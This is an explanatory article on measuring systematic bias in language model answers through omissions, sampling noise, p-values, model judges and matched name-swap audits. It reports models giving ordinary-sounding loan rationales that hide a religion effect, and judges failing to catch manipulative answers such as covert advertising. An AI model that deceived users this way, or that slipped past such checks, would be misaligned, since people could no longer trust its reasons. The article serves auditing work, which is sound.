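# Statistical detection of systematic bias in language model outputs

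## What systematic bias in a model's answers is

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing which pieces of text tend to follow which, and then writes text one small piece at a time. People ask these models about patients, job applicants, political parties and nations, and the answers may differ depending on the group. Systematic bias is a difference in answers between groups that persists when the questions are repeated.

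Suppose a model writes short descriptions of two groups, A and B, and some favourable fact, such as a high rate of volunteering, is equally true of both. The model mentions the fact in 60% of its answers about group A and 45% of its answers about group B. A single answer about group B that omits volunteering is not odd. It may be accurate and polite, a short description has to leave most things out, and 40% of the answers about group A omit the same fact. A reader can detect the gap of 15 percentage points only by collecting a few hundred answers about each group and counting how many mention volunteering.

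*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) found such a pattern in loan decisions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer on 2,500 applications, in versions that differed only in their information about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair where the decision flipped, the explanation for the rejection was that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern, while the explanation for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would pass as ordinary credit reasoning. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion as a reason.

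### Omission and commission

The gap between groups A and B consists of omissions. An omission is relevant content that an answer leaves out but could have included by some stated standard. A commission is content that an answer adds or alters, such as a slur, a stereotype or a false claim. Commissions are visible in the answer itself, but what counts as an omission depends on the standard, so changing the standard or the way answers are checked against it changes the number of omissions.

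Audits of AI medical scribes, programs that turn a consultation into a clinical note, show how much the measured share of an error type can vary between audits. *One note in three* (2026) cites an earlier audit of five scribe platforms in which omissions made up 76.3% of errors. Omissions were a far smaller share of the 618 errors in its own verified list, although its targeted searches had found more candidate omissions than candidates of any other specific type. Only 6.1% of candidate omissions passed verification, compared with 24.6% of candidate fabrications.

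Researchers who study automatic summaries use a similar pair of terms. In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) call it inclusion bias when a person's group affects how likely a summary is to mention them, and hallucination bias when the people a summariser invents belong to one group more often than another. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes inclusion bias as affecting whose voices readers hear and hallucination bias as affecting whose positions are distorted. One can occur without the other. When Steen and Markert swapped names and pronouns in news articles, gender had almost no effect on whom the summarisers mentioned, and the bias that did appear was mostly in the people they invented.

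Their work also shows that a poor choice of standard can give a misleading result. Male terms account for 62% of the gendered words in one of their two news collections and 74% in the other. A program that picks three sentences at random therefore looks biased against women when compared with an equal split, but almost perfectly even-handed when compared with the source articles.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), an audit of summarised care records, uses "inclusion bias" more broadly, for any case where the model chooses different facts for different groups. It uses "linguistic bias" for cases where the model words the same facts differently. In one pair of summaries, drawn from case notes identical except for gender, the man's mentions the Mental Health Act and the woman's mentions a specialist nurse instead, which is inclusion bias. In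 another pair, the man is "a disabled individual" and the woman "a wheelchair user", which is closer to linguistic bias.

The gap between 60% and 45% is inclusion bias. If the model had mentioned volunteering equally often for both groups, but written about group A's "devotion" and group B's "spare time", the mention rates (the shares of answers that contain the fact) would have matched and the bias would have been linguistic. The two types can overlap. An answer that replaces the name of a prize with "some recognition" changes the wording and also drops a fact, so whoever counts the answers has to decide beforehand how to classify it.

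### Difference and unfairness

Nothing so far shows that the 15-point gap is unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, for a systematic shift that some attribute of the input causes, and leave open whether the shift is unfair. Other writers include unfairness in the definition. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem*, quote Friedman and Nissenbaum's influential 1996 definition, under which biased computer systems "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. They also trace the word to a French term for a slant, which implied no blame. Of the 189 papers on AI bias that they reviewed, 155 gave no working definition, so a reader often cannot tell whether a reported bias is only a measured difference or also a claim of unfairness. The descriptive sense suits statistical work better, because counting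 answers can show that a difference exists but not that it is unfair.

Medical advice should sometimes differ between groups. According to the NHS's *Abdominal aortic aneurysm (AAA) screening*, the health service invites all men in England, in the year they turn 65, to a scan for a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. It does not usually offer the scan to women, whose risk is lower. Suppose a model advising 65-year-olds in England mentions the scan to nearly every man and hardly any woman. This gap is far larger than the one between 60% and 45%, but the advice is good, and mentioning the scan equally often to men and women would be a mistake.

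Auditors often set such cases aside. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency-department triage, excluded 22 case descriptions from its gender swaps because they involved pregnancy or complaints such as prostate or ovarian problems, which would make no clinical sense after a swap. The exclusion avoids implausible comparisons, but it also means the audit provides no evidence on how models behave in the cases where sex matters most.

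Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that the field puts too much emphasis on treating groups identically. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found that 32 are based on the idea that a model should ignore group differences. Yet American law sometimes requires people to take these differences into account. The military draft applies only to men, and a shop that bans headgear may apply the ban to a job applicant's baseball cap but must reasonably accommodate a hijab. Half of the 16,000 questions in their benchmark require a model to distinguish between groups and half require it to treat them alike, so a model that ignores groups fails the first half. Somebody must still decide which differences in treatment are warranted. Four of the benchmark's eight question sets concern fact or law, but the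 other four concern values, such as whether employers should make a special effort to recruit one group, and the researchers accept that users with other opinions may want other answers.

### Why one comparison proves nothing

Suppose a reader asks the model once about group A and once about group B, and finds the favourable fact only in the answer about A. This is weak evidence of systematic bias, because models sample their answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. One different draw can change the rest of the answer.

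If each answer is an independent draw, a reader who makes this single comparison will find the fact only in the answer about A 33% of the time, only in the answer about B 18% of the time, and in both or neither 49% of the time. An unbiased model that mentioned the fact in 52.5% of answers about each group would still produce the "only in A" result 25% of the time.

Users can reduce the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most likely token and in theory fixes the answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one large Qwen model still gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers varied because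 a server processes requests in batches whose size depends on the load, and batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. After the company rewrote the routines responsible, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Answers vary much more in ordinary use. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, collected 60,000 responses from AI search engines and found that two answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. When two items were nearly tied, even 25 repetitions identified the leader only 60% of the time. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search over the discussion site Reddit, describes each response as "one draw from a distribution" and reports that results for smaller communities were considerably less reproducible. This complicates comparisons between a large group and a small one, since answers about the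 small group may vary more even if the model favours neither.

Auditors therefore need to know how often an outcome changes when nothing about the group has changed. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) measured how often models that grade call-centre workers changed their judgements with and without a swap of identity details. After a swap, DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.88% of its judgements and Claude 3.5 Haiku changed 10.57%. Without one, DeepSeek-R1 still changed 9.00% and Claude 3.5 Haiku changed none. Noise of this kind could account for most of DeepSeek-R1's apparent bias, but not for Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

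Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, call the background rate the instability floor. They point out that for a yes-or-no outcome, a real group difference raises the rate of changed outcomes above the floor only by the square of the difference. For groups A and B, two answers about the same group disagree on whether to mention the fact about 49% of the time, while an answer about A and an answer about B disagree 51% of the time. A 15-point bias therefore adds only about two points of disagreement, which an auditor could easily dismiss. The bias is much clearer in the direction of the disagreements, with 33% of pairs favouring A and 18% favouring B. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) draws on the same work to explain that auditors cannot attribute a rate below the floor to the patient's race or sex. Such a rate does not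 rule out bias either.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and confidence interval

To test whether a gap is more than chance, statisticians first assume that it is chance, an assumption called the null hypothesis. For groups A and B, the null hypothesis is that the model mentions the fact at the same underlying rate for both, and that any gap in the sample is due to random sampling.

Suppose an auditor has 300 answers about each group, and the fact appears in 180 of those about A (60%) and 135 of those about B (45%). The auditor can remove the labels from all 600 answers, shuffle them, split them into two piles of 300 and record the gap between the piles, which is now due only to chance. If the auditor repeats this many times, a gap of 15 points or more in either direction appears about three times in ten thousand. That frequency is the p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as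 the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Researchers conventionally count a p-value below 0.05 as evidence against the null hypothesis.

With only 20 answers about each group, counts of 12 and 9 give the same percentages as before, 60% and 45%, but dealing the answers at random into two groups produces a gap at least that large about half the time. The model is just as biased, but the auditor has no good evidence of it. A high p-value therefore doesn't prove that the model treats the groups equally. A p-value also isn't the probability that the model is unbiased, though people often read it that way.

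A p-value is also a poor measure of how large a difference is. In the loan decisions studied by Arcuschin and colleagues, a gap of only 3.7 points had a p-value just under one in a million. To judge the size of a gap, an auditor needs a confidence interval, a range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. With 300 answers about each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to about 23 points in group A's favour. With 20, it runs from 46 points in A's favour to 16 points in B's, which is too wide to show which group the model favours. The 95% means that if auditors repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true gap. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the American standards agency, lists failure to quantify uncertainty accurately among the weaknesses of common ways to report AI benchmark results.

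### Possible causes

A low p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation for the gap, but several others remain possible. The training text may have contained less praise of group B, either because people wrote less of it or because a censor removed it. Developers may have introduced the gap later, while tuning the model on examples and ratings of good answers. Moderation rules may make the model more cautious about one group than the other, or somebody may have manipulated the model on purpose. Output statistics alone cannot distinguish these causes, because unbalanced training text and deliberate sabotage can both produce 60% against 45%. An investigator also needs evidence such as the training data, the tuning records or an earlier version of the model.

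## Why checks on single answers miss omissions

Most automatic checks on language models look at one answer at a time. A content-based detector judges an answer by what its text contains, sometimes together with the question or a source document. The simplest detectors search for particular words or phrases. A toxicity classifier is a small model trained on comments that people have marked as abusive or harmless, and it scores how likely a new text is to be abusive. Moderation models, such as OpenAI's Moderation and Meta's Llama Guard, sort text into categories such as hate or self-harm. A model judge is a general language model that is given written instructions, for example to decide whether a summary contains an error, and returns a verdict or score.

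Checking answers one at a time works for commissions, because a slur or an invented diagnosis appears in the answer. It works badly for omissions because an omission leaves no text to point at, each omission is usually defensible on its own, and false alarms outnumber the real cases when a problem is rare.

### No text to point at

Suppose a reviewer is correcting a list of supposed synonyms for "happy". The reviewer can check each word by asking whether it belongs, but can find a missing word only by thinking of it first. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* by giving the reviewer a perfect oracle that says whether any named item belongs. One question per entry exposes every wrong entry. But two possible complete lists may match on everything the reviewer can see and differ only in the items that are missing. The oracle's answers are then the same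 for both unless the reviewer names an item on which they differ. Omissions may still be noticed, but no human or machine can certify that nothing is missing without checking every possible item or having an outside guarantee, such as the number of items there should be.

Chen and colleagues used 240 sets of synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet to test how often models notice omissions. They made one version of each set with two wrong words added and another with two correct words removed, then asked models to correct both. A small Qwen model caught 71% of the additions and 10% of the removals. A version about ten times larger recovered 38% of the removed words, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every set that was already complete.

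In an easier task, where the stronger GPT-5.1 could see all 15 candidate words and a simple rule for choosing among them, it caught 94% of the wrong additions and 64% of the omissions. But it also removed words from 64% of the correct lists and added words to 54% of them. After subtracting these false alarms, its advantage over indiscriminate editing was 30 points for additions and 9 points for omissions, and the omissions figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

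*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) made the task easier still by giving models the complete original to compare with. It deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, then showed 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. The score, F1, combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its reported lines that really were missing; a perfect score is 100. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2, and no model scored above 40 on the code changes. When the test inserted foreign lines into poems instead of deleting lines, all three models tested scored about 99, including GPT-4.1-mini, which had scored only 30 on deletions from poems.

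Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deletions because of the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. While processing a token, a transformer compares it with the tokens before it and draws information from those that match best. Each earlier token has a "key", a set of numbers used in this comparison. An inserted line has keys, so the model can attend to it directly. A deleted line has none in the edited version, so the model can detect the deletion only from the lack of a match. To test this idea, Fu and colleagues put the marker "<missing line>" wherever they had deleted a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and its score on code changes rose from 35.7 to 64.9.

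This evidence is suggestive, but the marker also shows the location and number of the gaps, which would help any reader, with or without an attention mechanism. Scores on the simpler tasks have also risen a lot since. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a proposal for making AI evaluations easier to reproduce, reran the benchmark with rebuilt code and obtained 98.6 on poetry and 100 on number sequences. Scores on code changes remained poor, at 23 or 45 depending on how the benchmark's code was rebuilt. Attention evidently does not prevent a model from comparing two simple texts line by line. But an auditor who reads a description of group B has no complete original to compare it with.

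### Omissions in clinical notes

Medical scribes allow a more realistic test, because a judge can check a clinical note against a transcript of the consultation but has no perfect note to compare it with. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 500 pairs of notes. They first considered using notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of consultations, but all 98 notes they audited differed materially from the transcripts. So they extracted a list of facts from each transcript, used it to repair the note, and made a copy of the repaired note with one error. The copy omits a fact in 298 pairs and adds or alters one in the other 202.

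A panel of models rejected 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or because the note no longer read naturally. The final set therefore includes partial omissions, where a fragment or even a full restatement of the fact remains in another part of the note.

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices: whether the judge checks only that the note is faithful to the transcript or also that it is complete, whether it answers yes or no or gives a score from 0 to 10, and whether it runs once or eight times. They measured paired discrimination, which is how often a judge rates the flawed note below its clean twin, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.5. This measure is generous because there is no clean twin in ordinary use, so they also recorded how often each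 judge flagged a note on its own. The table gives the results for the 495 pairs in their main evaluation.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Runs | Paired discrimination, added or altered facts | Paired discrimination, omissions | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged clean notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
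| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Also completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Also completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Also completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Also completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design was far better at detecting added or altered facts (0.79 to 0.94) than omissions (0.50 to 0.63). Asking the judge to check completeness raised the number of flags, but nearly as much on clean notes as on flawed ones. None of the eight designs could identify notes with omissions at a false alarm rate a clinic could tolerate.

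Some judges are instructed to ignore omissions. The prompt for one that the researchers' own company uses in production includes the line "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting this exclusion did not help, as paired discrimination went from 0.518 to 0.505. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 0.556, still close to chance. The researchers also used an optimisation program to rewrite the judge's prompt, but none of the gains held up on consultations that were not used in the optimisation.

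Step-by-step reasoning and a different judge model each improved the detection of omissions somewhat. The eight designs ran without step-by-step reasoning, and allowing it in one of them raised its omission score from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller held-out set. A judge from Google's Gemini family also did better. In one design it flagged 20% of the notes with omissions and 2% of the clean ones. It scored 0.96 on added or altered facts in that design but only 0.68 on omissions, so the better model raised both scores and left most of the gap. The study's main weakness is that its omission labels come from its own construction process, and there was no outside set of physician labels to check them against.

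### Each omission is defensible on its own

Even a judge that notices every missing fact would learn little from one answer. In the running example, answers mention the fact 60% of the time for group A (the favoured treatment) and 45% of the time for group B (the disfavoured treatment). Suppose an ideal judge knows both rates, sees one answer that omits the fact, and has to say which treatment produced it.

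The fact is missing from 55% of answers under the disfavoured treatment and 40% under the favoured one, so its absence is 0.55/0.40 = 1.375 times as likely under the disfavoured treatment. This number is the likelihood ratio, and by Bayes' rule the judge multiplies the prior odds by it. If the judge began with even odds, they become 1.375 to 1, a probability of 58%. If the judge began with a 10% probability of the disfavoured treatment, it rises to only 13%.

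An answer that includes the fact is no more informative. The ratio is then 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, which moves even odds to a 43% chance of the disfavoured treatment. A judge that sees equal numbers of answers from each treatment and always guesses the more likely one will be right 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. No judge can do better using that one fact alone, however capable the underlying model is.

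Many answers together are much more informative than one, because the ratios multiply. If 20 independent answers about one group come from the disfavoured treatment and 11 of them omit the fact, as expected, even odds become about 2.5 to 1. With 100 answers and 55 omissions, they become about 96 to 1, a probability of 99%, although each answer on its own is no more suspicious than before.

If the judge instead treated every missing fact as a fault, it would flag 40% of the answers about group A, the favoured group, even though most readers would find nothing wrong with them. Fox and colleagues had the same problem with clinical notes. When they flagged a note for lacking any fact of at least moderate importance, they caught 59% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 36% of the clean ones, because good notes routinely leave such facts out.

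The number of omissions that a review confirms therefore depends heavily on how much benefit of the doubt the reviewer gives. *One note in three*, the audit of medical scribes discussed earlier, told its reviewing models to reject a suspected error whenever there was a defensible reason. The researchers then gave 1,295 of the suspected errors, of all types, to the same model with instructions to apply a lower bar for confirming an error. The share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A reviewer with a high bar will excuse nearly every missing mention of volunteering, and each decision may be reasonable even though the pattern across them is biased.

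### Rare problems and false alarms

Some problems are easy to see in a single answer but occur in very few answers. The difficulty is then the base rate, the share of all answers that have the problem. Suppose the base rate is 1%, and a detector flags 90% of the answers that have the problem (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the others (its false positive rate).

Out of 10,000 answers, 100 have the problem and the detector flags 90 of these. It also flags 5% of the remaining 9,900, which is 495. Of its 585 flags, only 90 are right, or about 15%. The general formula for this share, which is called precision, is

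precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

If the problem occurs in one answer in a thousand, precision falls to 1.8%. If it occurs in one in a hundred, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be right.

A detector with 15% precision can still be useful. Reviewers who read the 585 flagged answers will find 90 of the 100 problems without reading the other 9,415 answers. But they can't treat a flag as proof, and a company that blocked every flagged answer would mostly block good ones.

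Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, measured how far real detectors are from the accuracy this requires. They defined ten kinds of manipulative behaviour, including deliberate vagueness, false claims of authority, covert advertising and emotional manipulation. Their test set has 4,000 answers, 400 for each kind. Half of the answers contain the behaviour, expressed openly within a single reply. Human annotators checked the labels on a tenth of the set.

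The researchers first tried classifiers that turn each text into a list of numbers and learn which regions of the resulting space contain the bad examples. For several of the ten kinds of behaviour, F1 fell below 0.15 (where 1 is perfect) when the behaviour appeared in a context that was absent from the training data. The classifiers also flagged harmless answers that only shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones.

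They then tested ten model judges, and later added GPT-5.4. With a description of the exact behaviour to look for, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. An auditor often doesn't know what to look for, so the judges were also tested with a general instruction to find any hidden manipulation. The table shows the average error rates Srivastav and colleagues found for five of the judges under this general instruction. The last column shows the precision calculated from those averages, assuming a prevalence of 1%.

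| Judge | Manipulative answers missed | Other answers wrongly flagged | Share of flags that would be right at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 7% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 40% | 4% | 13% |
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 1% |

The judges with fewer false alarms generally missed more real cases. Reasoning models had no consistent advantage, and GPT-5.4 had fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more. Giving the judges all ten definitions at once helped less than naming the right one. With all ten, o3 still missed a third of the manipulative answers, and GPT-4.1's misses fell to 9% while its false alarms rose to 29%.

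A balanced test set makes this problem look less serious than it is. When GPT-4.1 was told what to look for and half the answers were bad, its precision for excessive caution, one of the ten behaviours, was 82%. At the same error rates, its precision would be about 19% if only one answer in twenty were bad.

Some of the false alarms may be correct, since an answer written to show one behaviour can contain another that the label doesn't mention. The researchers also assumed the low prevalence in real use rather than measuring it. Because the behaviours were visible in the text, the results are evidence about false alarms but provide little evidence about omissions. For the 15-point gap between groups A and B, the main obstacle is that a single answer doesn't show which treatment produced it. The base rate matters less because the omission is very common.

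### Checking against a list of facts

The clinical benchmark also suggests a partial fix for the problem that an omission leaves no text to point at. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts that should be in the note and then look for each one, instead of asking whether anything was missing. They did this in two ways.

The first method is a pipeline of separate steps. A model extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A judge then checks whether the note contains each remaining fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of the clean notes. The other method puts the same procedure into a single prompt and lets the model reason through it. It caught 36.9%, with false alarms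 on 6.2%, and cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. However, it returns only a score, while the pipeline also identifies the missing fact.

A further experiment suggests why this works. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. An omission is hard to detect from an overall score because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes it. On average, clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

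The pipeline may do better because it resembles the process that built the benchmark, which also began by listing facts from the transcript. The researchers answer that a much cruder list-and-check method, with its own prompts and a different model extracting the facts, did about as well on paired discrimination. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which method had produced which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time. However, the sample was small and the physician was one of the paper's authors.

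The repair also has limits. The pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions where the note restated the fact elsewhere, and the single prompt caught four. The pipeline's paired discrimination on added or altered facts was only 0.66, so a clinic would need an ordinary judge alongside it. On 261 real notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 52% of those with a verified omission but also 22% of those in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be omissions the audit missed.

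Human reviewers may not share the models' weakness at spotting omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that reviewers need not be worse at catching omissions than factual errors. Physicians may do relatively well on omissions because they already know what a message to a patient should contain.

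A check on a clinical note can take its list of expected facts from the transcript. An open request to describe group B has no transcript, so somebody has to list the facts a good description would include. If volunteering isn't on that list, the check won't detect its omission. Models do not reliably produce such lists. Across four sizes of Qwen model, Chen and colleagues found F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.77 when the models judged whether given words satisfied a simple rule, but only 0.26 to 0.48 when they had to write out all the words that did. Letting GPT-5.1 reason reduced this gap from 0.26 to 0.01, but the prompt in that test contained a precise rule, and no such rule determines what belongs in a fair description of a group of people.

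Even a perfect list with a perfect checker would not show, from answers about group B alone, that the model treats group B worse. Given 300 answers about group B, the checker would report that 165 omit volunteering. It would report the same for a model that omits volunteering in 55% of its answers about every group. To tell the two models apart, the auditor has to run the same check on 300 comparable answers about group A, of which only 120 omit volunteering. The checker then serves as a grader, labelling answers so that the auditor can count them, and any errors it makes more often for one group than the other will distort the comparison.

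## Building matched comparisons

An auditor who wants to compare answers about groups A and B needs questions that match in every other respect. Researchers who study hiring discrimination faced this problem long before language models existed. Employers may invite fewer Black applicants than white ones to interview, but real applicants also differ in education, experience and the jobs they apply for. A gap in interview rates alone does not show how an employer would have treated the same application under another name.

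### From fictitious CVs to language models

Correspondence studies deal with this by sending employers fictitious applications that are identical except for a signal of identity, usually the name. In the best-known one, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applications with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points over a base of 6.5% (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 2.1 points in that experiment, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gives 1.6 points for comparisons within the same employer and occupation.

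The method suits language models well because researchers can give a model both versions of a CV in separate conversations, thousands of times, whereas an employer who receives the same CV twice may become suspicious.

Correspondence studies are close to a test of what computer scientists call counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues defined it in 2017. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have had the same probability had the person belonged to another group. In symbols,

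P(Ŷ_{G←a}(U) = y | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ_{G←b}(U) = y | X = x, G = a)

for every possible decision y. Here G is the person's group, X is the other information about them, U stands for background factors that group membership does not affect, and Ŷ is the decision. The arrow marks an imagined change of group.

A matched pair, meaning two prompts that are identical except for the group they signal, allows a simpler test. If x is the shared text and m means that the answer mentions the favourable fact, the model treats the groups alike on this prompt when

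P(m | x, A) = P(m | x, B).

In the running example the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.45.

A name swap is the simpler test, but it is narrower because it leaves the rest of the CV unchanged. In the full definition, changing a person's group also changes whatever group membership causes, such as the school they went to. A screening model that rejects everyone from certain schools could pass every name swap and still reject one group far more often.

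Either test makes sense only when the right answer does not depend on the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts its audit of race and gender to questions such as whether an employer in New Hampshire may refuse to pay overtime.

### Writing the pairs and checking them

The auditor starts with a task that people really give to models. For groups A and B, this could be a short profile for a local newspaper. The auditor can write the prompts or take them from real users, but needs many of them because a difference can depend on a single word. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took a real request for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's mix of education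 and engineering projects varied with the user's name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

Next, the auditor changes only the group signal. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) recommends that all versions use the same request, word for word. Dialect is the exception because the wording is itself the signal, so the versions can match only in meaning.

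Auditors can easily change more than they intend. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Work history, education and skills were the same in all twelve. But the researchers also added adjectives such as "decisive" to the male versions and "empathetic" to the female versions, because people often describe men and women in this way. Every model estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%. The researchers then took 300 CVs and varied the adjectives separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest. Without this check, an auditor might have attributed the whole gap to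 gender.

A second check is whether the model can detect the signal. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the candidate's ethnic group, the models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white ones 8%. Otherwise, they mostly answered that they could not tell. Finding no difference between white and Native American candidates would therefore be weak evidence of equal treatment.

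If the model sees both candidates at once, their order can also affect the result. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which the effects of ties and of a preference for one position were comparable to the demographic effects. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders.

Finally, the auditor collects enough answers to separate the group difference from chance. A thousand answers to one prompt measure the gap on that prompt precisely but give no information about other prompts, so auditors usually spread their queries across many prompts. Eloundou and colleagues drew two names from each group for every prompt, which gave four comparisons per prompt. Gao and colleagues asked each question once at temperature zero and varied the prompts by using 6,006 different job postings.

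### First-person fairness

Most hiring audits examine how a model evaluates a third person. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI instead studied fairness towards the user, which they call first-person fairness. ChatGPT can store a user's name in its memory, and in 2024 it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats.

The team took the opening messages of real conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. The final collection had 1.1 million distinct prompts, covering 66 tasks such as writing a story or a CV. They used only opening messages because a different first answer might have changed the user's next message.

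They then had GPT-4o judge whether pairs of answers to the same prompt reflected a harmful stereotype. Chance alone produces some of these pairs, such as education projects for a woman and engineering projects for a man, but it produces the reverse equally often. The team therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

net stereotype rate = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair).

The result is zero if the name makes no difference.

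For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% on random English prompts for all models tested. It was higher on open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on story writing, but every other model stayed below 1% on every task. The team found no significant gender or race differences in the quality of answers. They also tested models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found stereotype rates roughly 3 to 12 times as high.

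These figures depend on a model's judgement of what counts as a harmful stereotype. GPT-4o's ratings correlated strongly with people's for gender (0.86) but weakly for comparisons of Hispanic and white names (0.34), so the results for race are less reliable. Across tasks, the rates were also about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the user's custom instructions. Outsiders cannot reproduce the numbers because the conversations are private, but they can apply the method to other data.

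### What else a name signals

Names are convenient but ambiguous. Besides ethnicity, a name can suggest a person's age, religion, income or education. Abeliuk and colleagues point out that in Chile, "María Quispe" signals both an ethnicity and a social class. A model that treats Emily better than Lakisha may be reacting to race, to an assumption about income, or to both.

The social class a name suggests can affect a model's output by itself. Abeliuk and colleagues extended the first-person method to Chilean names, comparing those typical of high and low social status. Most differences across nine kinds of task were small and not significant. In career advice, however, GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with high-status names, by about half a standard deviation. Qwen-2.5 did the reverse, and the newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers didn't correct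 for the number of models, tasks and measures they examined together, so the pattern needs confirmation. But it suggests an audit of ethnic names could pick up a class effect whose direction depends on the model.

Some confounds have no social meaning. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) cites An and Rudinger's earlier finding that a name's frequency and the number of tokens it takes up can each contribute to apparent bias. Using many names per group reduces the influence of any single name, but it doesn't help if nearly all the names in one group are rarer than those in the other. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each group.

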